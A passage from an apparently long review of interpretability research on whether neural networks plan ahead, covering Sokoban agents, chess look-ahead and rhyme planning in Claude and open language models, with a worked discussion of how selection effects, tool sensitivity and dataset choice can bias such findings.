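Their 2025 study settles part of the disagreement by examining the network's weights, which extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases it, and rival routes for the same box suppress each other until one remains. Plans therefore do compete, but the network seems to select short routes mainly because they connect first, not because it calculates their length.

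Taufeeque and colleagues then cleared the information stored from earlier steps in the 59 path channels, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing just 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

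The researchers contrast this approach with the single-prompt graphs of Lindsey and colleagues. The network's weights are the same on every level, so a mechanism found in them is available on every level. This makes them a much better basis for a general claim than a single-prompt graph, but finding a mechanism in the weights does not by itself show how often it determines the move. The description is also incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

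A general claim about planning is easier to test in Sokoban because its scope can be stated exactly. "This network plans when it plays Sokoban" can mean that it plans on levels generated by a particular program. Anyone can sample those levels at random, run the network on them and count how often it forms a plan and follows it. A plan also has few possible contents, since a probe classifies each square as one of four directions or "never". There is no comparable list of the poems a language model might write or the ideas it might plan towards.

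Chess is a closed domain too, and researchers could sample positions from ordinary games. The look-ahead studies used puzzles instead, so they leave open how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. (A later section examines more generally how such choices affect the evidence.)

The Sokoban evidence comes much closer to supporting a claim about the whole domain. Bush and colleagues could read plans on unfiltered levels, and the later interventions worked on medium and hard ones. But the interventions in the table do not measure how often the plan controls the network's moves across the full range of levels it learned from, because none of them used a random sample of unfiltered levels, though such a test would be fairly easy to run.

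Researchers can also easily find out where such a claim stops being true. The networks had trained only on 10×10 grids, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage to let it play on larger ones. It solved simple but long zigzag levels on grids up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however much extra time it had. On a varied collection of other people's levels, it solved 221 of 486 that fitted within the original grid size but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both directions. Beyond Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a similar network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they say that whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains unanswered".

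## How does the choice of tasks, prompts and tools affect the evidence?

Researchers can't sample everything a language model might write the way they can sample Sokoban levels, so they have to choose cases, and they mostly choose ones where they expect to find something. This can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases they study differ systematically from the cases their claim is about.

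### Where selection enters

Selection can enter a study of planning at five points, each with a documented example: when researchers choose a task, drop inputs the model gets wrong, drop cases their tools can't explain, set the strength of an intervention, and decide what to publish.

Researchers usually start with tasks that seem to call for planning. Maar and colleagues chose rhyming and question answering because planning is "particularly transparent" there. In these tasks, general rules predict what kind of word will come and where, but the words just before it don't determine which word it is. Hanna and Ameisen wrote three sets of sentences in which a later word determines an earlier one. One set tests the choice between "a" and "an", as in "an accountant". Another uses sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", and the third tests the choice between "el" and "la"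 before a Spanish noun. They also picked kinds of sentence that the models had probably seen in training, since models tend to do better on those. These tasks are sensible places to look, but in ordinary text a later word rarely determines an earlier one so directly, so the results probably overstate how often a model plans in general.

Most studies keep only inputs on which the model succeeds. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give the usual reason in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which is that it only makes sense to look for a circuit behind something the model reliably does. But this filter can create an apparent effect. In one experiment, Hanna and Ameisen kept only the couplets that a model had rhymed successfully, removed the last word of each second line, and had the model supply it again. The model produced the original rhyme almost every time when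 given its original line, but only about 60% of the time when given a line it had written while the researchers steered it towards a different rhyme.

This could suggest backward planning, since the original lines seem to prepare better for the original rhyme. However, the researchers had kept only original lines on which the model had already rhymed, which partly guaranteed the near-perfect score. Hanna and Ameisen warn that this filter inflates the score.

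The researchers' tools also affect which cases they can explain. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts, and the failures may not be random. When they studied how Claude finds the opposite of "petit" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, which their graphs can't show. If Claude plans some of its poems in a similar way, the researchers might not see the plan. The limits of the tools can therefore make planning look either less common or more common than it is.

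Researchers also have to choose settings for their interventions. To change the rhyme of a couplet, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the old rhyme by −3 and those for the new rhyme by 7, values they found "via manual search". Maar and colleagues multiplied their steering vector by 1.5 because values slightly above 1 worked more consistently. For each model and pair of rhymes, they also compared every layer and more than one position in the text, and used the combination that produced the intended effect most strongly.

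If researchers pick the best of many settings and measure its effect on the same data, noise can look like an effect. This is probably a minor problem for Maar and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 couplets for each measurement. A bigger problem is that the most effective setting may make a model do something that its own activity would never make it do. Hanna and Ameisen, in a related experiment, steered models towards particular words in stories and found that the outcome was sensitive to the steering strength. But if researchers search for the best setting and still find no effect, their negative result is more convincing.

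The last choice is what to publish, and it is the hardest to document because failed attempts usually leave no public record. The clearest example is Lindsey and colleagues, who present success cases and left out "An astronomer", which has only a tiny plan, though they may simply have found it less interesting. Weak results are sometimes published. Hanna and Ameisen reported that their Spanish experiments were less successful, although they put the details in an appendix.

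### What selection does to a percentage

Suppose a study finds planning in half of its inputs. To see what this implies about all the inputs of that kind, let $p$ be the true share on which the model plans. Researchers include a planning input in their study with probability $a$, and any other input with probability $b$. From $N$ inputs, they will on average choose $Npa$ planning inputs and $N(1-p)b$ others. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of planning among the chosen inputs:

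$$\text{observed odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

So the observed odds equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the selection chances.

For example, suppose a model plans on 100 of 1,100 prompts. If researchers select half of those 100 prompts and 5% of the other 1,000, they get 50 of each. They would observe planning in half of their sample, although the model plans on only about 9% of all the prompts.

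In this example, the researchers were ten times as likely to choose a planning prompt as any other prompt, but that factor is an assumption. To measure it in a real study, researchers would need to know how often the model plans on the prompts they left out, and they don't know that.

The chess puzzles give some idea of how large such a ratio can be. After Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles, the share in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move rose from 47% to 83%. The odds rose from about 0.9 to 4.9, so these puzzles were about 5.5 times as likely to pass the filter as the others. This ratio is for a visible property of the puzzles rather than for look-ahead itself, but it shows that an ordinary filter can have a strong effect.

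When researchers apply several filters in a row, the ratios multiply. Four filters that each made planning inputs 1.8 times as likely to pass as other inputs would together make them about ten times as likely to pass. The strength of an intervention doesn't affect this ratio, because changing it doesn't change which inputs are in the sample.

### What an imperfect tool does to it

A tool that overlooks some plans has the opposite effect. Suppose it detects a fraction $s$ of the plans that are there, its sensitivity, and never reports a plan that isn't. If the model plans on a share $p$ of the inputs, the researchers will observe planning on a share $q = sp$, so the true share is

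$$p = \frac{q}{s}$$

If researchers observe planning on half of the inputs, and their tool has no false positives but detects only 70% of the cases where the model plans (a sensitivity of 0.7), then the model actually plans on about 71% of the inputs. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the model plans on all of them. The sensitivity can't be lower than that, because the model would have to plan on more than 100% of the inputs.

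Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of Claude's poems, but their auxiliary network may have missed some plans. Claude planned about half of the poems they examined if the network missed none, and all of them if it missed half. Some tools do miss a lot. For example, Hanna and Ameisen write that their automatic rule for finding rhyme features has only "moderate recall", so it misses many of the features it should find.

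Both biases can occur in one study. If researchers choose their inputs before running the tool, we can correct first for the plans the tool missed and then for the biased choice of inputs. The table shows the true share of planning inputs when researchers observe planning in half of their sample.

| How much likelier researchers were to choose a planning input | Tool finds every plan | Tool finds 70% of plans | Tool finds 60% of plans |
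|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| 3 times | 25% | 45% | 63% |
| 10 times | 9% | 20% | 33% |

These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that we can learn little from finding plans in half of the inputs if we don't know how researchers chose those inputs or how many plans the tool misses.

The calculation also assumes that the tool never reports a plan that isn't there, which is doubtful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar results from neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. In one, a probe trained on the activity of such a network predicted better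 than chance whether a film review was positive or negative. The paper also cites work in which methods for finding circuits produced plausible explanations of random networks.

If the tool reports a plan on a fraction $f$ of the inputs without one, the observed share becomes $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and so

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, detecting plans in half of the cases implies that half of the cases do involve plans, because the missed plans and false positives cancel out. Correcting only for missed plans would have given an estimate of 71%.

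Labeling features carries a higher risk of false positives than intervening on them, because a person has to decide what each feature means and can easily get it wrong. When an intervention changes what the model writes in the predicted way, the result is less likely to be an accident, especially if random changes of the same size don't have the same effect.

### When a different dataset changes the interpretation

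The calculations so far cover only whether researchers find or miss "planning." The choice of inputs can also change what they think they have found.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an earlier language model that turns each sentence into a vector. To find out what a neuron responded to, they ran the model on a large collection of sentences and read the ten that activated the neuron most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have reached a simple but wrong explanation of the neuron.

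Other neurons showed the same effect as neuron 221. Two people looked for patterns in sets of sentences, without knowing whether each set held the top examples for one of 25 randomly selected neurons or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets, compared with 14% of the random ones. But the pattern depended on the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

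They also tried random directions in the model's activity, which they had no reason to think meant anything, and found patterns just as often. This is partly because the model gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also covers a different part of the language, so the kind of sentence found furthest along a given direction varies between datasets.

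Studies of planning label features partly by the texts that activate them. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, count a feature as relevant to a planned word if it promotes that word in the output or if the word occurs in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most, and those texts depend on the dataset. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions guard against wrong labels to some extent, since suppressing a mislabeled feature shouldn't have the predicted effect.

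Interventions can also mislead if researchers look only at the average effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, describes two cases its writer came across. In one, a model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A feature seemed important for the task as a whole, but it was active only in the variant where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went ..."). In the other, researchers steered a model towards expressing support for gun rights. The steering worked smoothly on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the examples.

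An average can make a mechanism seem to operate throughout a dataset when it operates on only some inputs. For example, if an intervention raises a score by 2 on half of the inputs and does nothing on the rest, the average rises by 1.

The accountant experiments show how this could happen. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun, models got worse at choosing "an" but hardly any worse at choosing "a". When they boosted those features on sentences that a model had got wrong, the model improved greatly on "an" and barely at all on "a". This is probably because "a" is the more common article, so a model can get it right by default and needs the noun only to override that default. Hanna and Ameisen reported the results for "a" and "an" separately. A single average would have depended on how many nouns in their dataset begin with a vowel, and readers could have mistaken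 it for a general fact about how the model chooses articles.

Rai and colleagues tested more systematically how far a circuit depends on the dataset. They took four tasks that are common in circuit research, none of them about planning, and wrote 32 variants that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They found a circuit for each variant, disabled everything outside it, and measured how much of the model's performance remained on other variants. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the model with the whole circuit disabled.

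Both circuits carried over to the other variant in only 43 of 136 comparisons between two variants in the same model. Just one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One task was to read a list of objects and boxes and say which object was in a given box. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, however, the circuits always carried over.

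Combining different inputs in one dataset doesn't solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the standard method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. This circuit was mostly the separate circuits for the two tasks put together, although its scores could be mistaken for evidence of a shared mechanism. The circuit for addition alone had scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone had scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit that researchers find by averaging over many couplets could be a similar mixture, with planning on some couplets and improvisation on others.

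### Is this cherry-picking?

Critics of mechanistic interpretability call much of this selection cherry-picking. They accept that examples help to explain an idea, but they object to papers that argue from one attractive example after another, without a systematic test or any allowance for how many possibilities the researchers looked at. A large network has so many neurons and connections that a patient search will find some that seem to fit almost any explanation. Researchers can pick tasks in the same way, and if they don't explain their choice, readers can't tell how many other tasks gave messier results. The critics also worry that if people judge methods by their best examples, the field will develop methods that do well in the best case, while checking whether a system is safe depends on the typical and worst cases.

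Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, extend this criticism to the whole field. They cite the BERT illusion and a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The Chinchilla researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed responsible for one task, but those components performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field deserves fewer resources and that people should assume it won't succeed. Their examples are a good reason to doubt that a mechanism extends beyond the inputs on which researchers found it, but they are much weaker evidence that the mechanism wasn't operating on those inputs.

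The best reply to the charge of cherry-picking is that one case is enough to show that a mechanism exists, even if researchers chose where to look. Someone who wants to show that otters still live in a county will search the rivers, not a random selection of fields, and needs to find only one otter. In the same way, researchers who want to know whether a network can look ahead at all should start with inputs where look-ahead would help most. A random sample could easily miss the mechanism, either because the network seldom uses it or because simpler mechanisms produce the same output. Jenner and colleagues justify their choice of chess positions this way.

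Choosing a promising place to look also doesn't guarantee a positive result. Sandmann and colleagues point out that neither they nor Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles for the presence of a look-ahead mechanism. Both teams filtered puzzles using only the networks' answers, so they could have examined Leela's internals and found no such mechanism.

This reply works for claims that planning occurs, but not for claims about how often it occurs. Similarly, the share of riverbanks with otters is weak evidence of how common otters are across the county.

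Even an existence claim depends on the reliability of each individual finding. Suppose a tool wrongly reports a plan on 5% of the prompts where there is none. Researchers who try it on 20 such prompts then have a 64% chance of at least one false discovery, because $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. If they publish only that prompt, it will look like an existence proof. To rule this out, they need a further test that doesn't just repeat the evidence that led them to choose the prompt. The rabbit couplet meets this requirement reasonably well, because Lindsey and colleagues chose it for its graph and then tested it by intervening on Claude itself.

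## Has rhyme planning been found in other language models?

The rabbit couplet is good evidence that one model planned one line. Three studies from 2026 looked for rhyme planning in other models by testing many couplets on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Their conclusions seem to contradict each other. In January, Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters (1B). In April, Hanna and Ameisen reported that even the larger models they studied seldom plan far ahead. In May, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reported that only one of 14 models uses rhyme information at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's candidate words.

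The results conflict much less than the headlines do, because the three teams tested for different things.

### What the three teams did

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1B to 32B parameters. They used 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of 10 rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme with each other, such as "king" and "ring"). They computed steering vectors from 85 lines per family and kept the other 20 for testing. They steered at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In all but two models, which rhymed poorly to begin with, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering.

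They also tested whether the second line prepares for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. For example, a model might be given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it supplies "trick" or another word in the original rhyme family more often than chance, the words before it favour that rhyme. All 23 models scored above chance.

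Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, on 985 first lines covering 43 topics. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound. For example, it followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "A love that grows in tender fruit". Then, at the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the old rhyme and boosted those for a new one. In the larger models, about 40% of the resulting lines ended in the new rhyme.

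This 40% covers only the couplets that the team steered, all of which the model had already rhymed successfully, so its rate on them without steering was 100%. The normal rate of 60% covers all the first lines, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40%.

Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70B parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line and tested them on 200 more. If a model stores the rhyme at the line break, a probe there should do better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the probe's advantage at the line break grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the advantage was clear in the largest model of each family but not in models with 8B parameters or fewer.

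They then used patching to test whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activity from one run into the other and sampled 20 completions per pair. A successful patch on the "fright" prompt produced lines such as "and hoped that someone would appear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer gave the new rhyme in 63% of samples, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. Patching the line break had little or no effect in the other 13 models, although patching the rhyme word worked in most of them.

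| Study | Models | Test | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models in four families, 1B–32B | Steer at the rhyme word or the line break, then have the model fill in the last word without the first line | The new rhyme appears, and the lead-up favours the rhyme more than chance | Steering at the rhyme word works in all models, and all lead-ups beat chance. Steering at the line break clearly works only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
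| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B–14B | Steer rhyme features at the end of the first line, then compare the old and new lead-ups | The new rhyme appears, and the new lead-up makes it likelier than the old one does | About 40% new rhymes in the larger models, but no strong backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models in three families, 0.6B–70B | Probe and patch the rhyme word and the line break | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B passes, with a peak of 63% (interval 48–78%) |

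### Changing the cue or changing the plan

Much of the conflict comes from where the researchers intervened. A model that never plans writes most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then uses the last word of the first line to choose a rhyme. If that word is "brick" and researchers make the activity there resemble the activity at "pain", the model rhymes with "pain" instead and ends the second line with "rain". A model that had planned its rhyme in advance would also switch to "rain", so steering at the rhyme word doesn't distinguish the two models.

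Maar and colleagues reason that if a position held no plan for the rhyme, changing it would not change the rhyme in a predictable way. This doesn't hold for the rhyme word at the end of the first line, because that position contains the cue as well as any plan. Their result for all 23 models therefore shows that the models use the end of the first line to choose a rhyme, as any model that rhymes on purpose must, but it doesn't show when they choose it.

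The same objection applies to the forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report, since the features they changed represent the sound of the rhyme word. Their own circuits suggest that Qwen-3 does little planning at the start of the second line and retrieves the rhyme's sound near the end. There, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The retrieved sound then makes rhyming words more likely. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

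Steering at the line break is more informative because it leaves the rhyme word unchanged. A model that chose its rhyme only by attending to "brick" would still rhyme with "brick". If the rhyme changes, the model must have used information about the rhyme from the line break.

But it may have read only a copy of the sound there. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. When they patched in the new rhyme through these heads alone, it appeared in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect. This convincingly explains how the rhyme reaches the line break, but a model could copy a sound forward and still not choose a word until the last moment. The Claude study does offer evidence that the model represented a particular word,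 because suppressing "rabbit" left "habit" available.

Testing whether a model plans a specific word, and not just a rhyme sound, requires two candidate words that rhyme with each other. Maar and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix. They gave two models the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and steered them at the line break towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so copying a sound can't explain a preference between them. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, a weaker effect than steering had on rhyme families.

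This is the closest result in an open model to the one for "rabbit", but it comes from a single prompt. The vectors came from first lines written to suggest "night" or "light", so they may have represented the general topic of darkness or brightness rather than a planned word. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

### Two tests of backward planning

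A model may store the rhyme early without using it to prepare the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues found such preparation in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found no strong sign of it in any of theirs. Both teams studied Qwen3 models, so a difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement.

The fill-in test removes the first line and the steering, so it measures the effect of the lead-up alone. The team sampled 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family, enough to detect even a slight tilt towards the rhyme. For example, Gemma-2-9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most readers could guess the last word of that lead-up without seeing the first line.

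But a model can score above chance without planning. A first line that ends in "wing" is often about birds, and a second line about birds might well end in "sing" because of its subject. The baseline in this test is how often words from other rhyme families turn up, so it doesn't correct for the effect of subject. The steered version of the test is more convincing because it changes the target rhyme while keeping the first line and its subject the same. In most models, the steered lead-ups favoured the new rhyme about as much as normal lead-ups favour the original one.

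Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a prepared lead-up helps a model already aiming for the rhyme. They kept steering towards the new rhyme and gave the model either the lead-up it had written under steering or the original one. If the steered lead-up had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more often after it. The two lead-ups worked about equally well, though the 8B and 14B models did slightly better with the steered one. The researchers didn't consider that difference large enough to call it strong backward planning.

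This is a harder test to pass. Steering already pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme, so the lead-up can only add to that effect, and many lead-ups fit some word with the right sound. The experiment also used at most 100 couplets per model, so it could easily miss a small benefit. A lead-up that favours a rhyme on its own can therefore make little difference when steering is also pushing the model towards that rhyme.

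Steering did change the words leading up to the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a line sampled at random from the same model. So the rhyme features influenced these words but did not clearly make them fit the new rhyme, which meets the loose definition of backward planning but not the strict one.

Both teams also found signs that the rhyme mainly influences word choice late in the line. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that bring rhyme information into the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the next word mostly near the end of the second line. In a minority of Qwen-3's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a specific word slightly before the model wrote it, such as a "night" feature that was active before "in the night". Preparing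 a short phrase like this would raise the score on the fill-in test, but it involves much less planning than shaping a whole line around its last word.

### The agreement on Gemma-3-27B

The studies agree well about steering at the line break, the only place where it can separate a stored rhyme from the original cue. Maar and colleagues found that steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui used different prompts and a different method, and got the same positive result for Gemma-3-27B. They also found nothing comparable in Qwen3 or Llama 3, but didn't test Gemma-2-9B.

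Ma and Rui then repeated the comparison with steering vectors like those Maar and colleagues used. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of lines from Gemma-3-27B, but in almost none from the largest Qwen3 and Llama models. This makes the line-break effect in Gemma-3-27B the best-replicated finding about rhyme in an open model.

Several details make the 63% result more credible. It comes from the best of the model's 62 layers, and picking the best layer can exaggerate an effect, but patching all the layers at once gave 67%. In the other 13 models, patching all layers at the line break gave the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. The patching prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, so the patch couldn't work just by changing how the line began. The main weakness is that the result rests on only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best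 layer ranged from 40% to 90% between them.

The model can use either the rhyme word or the line break to produce a rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked later words in Gemma-3-27B from attending to one or both of them. The model could no longer rhyme well with both blocked. It still could with only one blocked, although the words leading up to the rhyme favoured it most when nothing was blocked. Ma and Rui describe a handoff around layer 30, where patching the rhyme word stops working and patching the line break starts to work. The blocking experiment suggests that the model can rhyme without this handoff.

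The stored rhyme also seems to affect the words leading up to the final rhyme. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B at the line break, these words favoured the new rhyme nearly as much as when the steering was at the rhyme word. Among the open models, the evidence for backward planning in couplets is therefore strongest for these two, at least in the sense of preparing for a sound. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their study did not test for this.

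Nobody knows why these models differ from the others. Size alone can't explain it, because Gemma-2-9B has a line-break site while Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma splits the comma and line break at the end of a line into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also split them, and patching their line breaks had no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the site depends on both scale and architecture, but this is hard to judge from a single positive model.

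In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but replacing that activity had almost no effect. Being able to read information from a model's activity therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. These models may still plan somewhere else, for instance at the rhyme word, where no test so far has separated a plan from the cue.

### Two searches in smaller models

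Earlier, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Claude's line did. The researchers counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a particular later word and subtracting it stopped that word from appearing. Subtracting it also had to change the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met these conditions anywhere in the line. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final word, so the researchers think the model improvised.

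They conclude that planning is "not universal", which contradicts the headline claim of Maar and colleagues. But they offer only one couplet as evidence about rhyming, which shows at most that the model doesn't always plan. They also use much stricter criteria. A model that stored only the sound of its rhyme could pass Maar and colleagues' tests but fail these stricter ones, because no feature would represent the specific word "habit". Their method might also miss a plan if the auxiliary network that supplies the features didn't capture it.

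In September 2026, Jacopin (2026) reported a more extensive search in *Planning or Improvisation?*, which tried to reproduce the Claude intervention on four models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. Jacopin suppressed features that promote words from one rhyme family and injected a feature for a word from another, at one token after another.

In most combinations of model and features, the intervention worked only at the last token before the rhyme, even though the sweep included every line break and every earlier rhyme word. The injected word became probable enough to change the text in only two of seven combinations.

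These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment in which the models wrote the whole last line of a four-line poem, and collected 8,640 lines with and without interventions at the line break. The models usually wrote the injected word immediately. Gemma-2-2B, for example, began 703 out of 720 lines with "around". A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the poem's original "about", so the intervention had a strong effect that didn't last to the end of the line.

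In the same experiment, whether the intervention appeared to work depended on how lines were counted. By a simple count, the number of Gemma-2-2B's lines that ended in the new rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of these lines repeated the injected word at both ends. After Jacopin excluded lines in which the word appeared before the end, the count was 20 without the intervention and 4 with it. Jacopin chose this correction after seeing the data, but even the original count was too small to suggest that the intervention had changed the rhyme much.

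Both experiments could have failed because the features were wrong, so Jacopin also used patching, which needs no features. For Gemma-2-2B, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, and copied all the activity at the following line break from one poem to the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The result matches what Ma and Rui found in small models with a similar method.

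These are good reasons to think that Gemma-2-2B doesn't choose its rhyme at the line break. The evidence is weaker for the other three models, which weren't given the patching test. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, and suggests that this kind of planning may appear only in larger models. The results aren't evidence about Claude.

Jacopin also reran the steering method of Maar and colleagues on three of their 23 models. Steering halved the rhyme rate in Llama-3.2-3B, as expected, but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B. The steering vectors also differed greatly in size between models, so applying the same multiplier may not be the same intervention in each. The rerun was small (the drop in Llama came from six lines), but it is a reason to be cautious about ranking models by how well steering works.

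### Repeating an effect and repeating a mechanism

These studies replicate different parts of the Claude result. Researchers replicate the effect when a similar intervention changes another model's output in a similar way. This is much easier than replicating the mechanism, which requires finding that the other model produces the behaviour through corresponding parts with similar functions. Different mechanisms can produce the same effect.

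In Jacopin's first experiment, the injection worked at only one token in the small models, as injecting "green" did in the Claude study, so a graph of the results has the same shape. But in Claude that token was the line break, several words before the rhyme, while in the small models it was almost always the token right before the rhyme. An injection there can push the next word into the output without any plan. Jacopin concludes that the study reproduced the shape of the result but not its mechanism. Randomly chosen features also had most of their effect at the last token, which suggests that the location is weak evidence about rhyme.

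The line-break site in Gemma-3-27B is a closer match, because changing activity there alters a rhyme several words later. Some internal parts match too. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when no rhyme is left to find. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't show this pattern at the line break, which fits the finding that steering there failed.

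The feature in Gemma-2-9B represents a sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular candidate words and showed that suppressing one of them changed the words leading up to the rhyme. None of the later studies found such word features at the line break of an open model, or showed that suppressing one changes the words before the rhyme.

The findings about attention heads are also hard to combine. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. The two in Gemma-2-9B carry it from the end of the first line to the words of the second, and they accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four selected couplets. These are different stages, so the studies don't show that the two models use the same circuit. The heads also can't be compared with Claude's, because the original method didn't explain Claude's attention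 patterns.

Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiment. They can ask Claude for more couplets, but they can't read or change its internal activity, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They also lack the auxiliary network of 30 million features that the researchers used to find "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues therefore write that the findings "cannot be independently reproduced", and every later study tests a different model. Failing to find planning in another model is evidence against the claim that such planning is widespread, but it can't show that the original finding was wrong.

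Building the same tools for an open model is possible but takes a lot of computing time. Maar and colleagues used a simpler method because, they note, training an auxiliary network of this type takes days on a powerful processor even for a modest model. Jacopin used networks published by others, which had between ten and two thousand times fewer features than Anthropic's. Jacopin also chose features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a word Claude had written, while Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. That search may favour features that act only at the last moment.

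Small choices of this kind can change the result a lot. In one model that Jacopin tested, replacing a single injected feature raised the word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times, though it was still below 1%. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model and features, so even the exact settings from the Claude study might not work in other models.

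## Does a model that plans in one task also plan in others, and in ordinary text?

The couplet studies tested many models on a single task, so they can't show whether planning carries over to other tasks. Three of the teams have also run experiments on grammar, question answering and computer code, which make it possible to compare tasks within one model. They found some planning in each area, but the results varied a lot between tasks, even within a single model.

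### Grammar

Hanna and Ameisen ran their main grammar test on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, like the one that leads to "an accountant". Of these, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". All five Qwen-3 models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest, with 0.6B and 1.7B parameters, always chose "a", so they got every "an" case wrong. The 4B and 8B models did better on the "an" cases, but only the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

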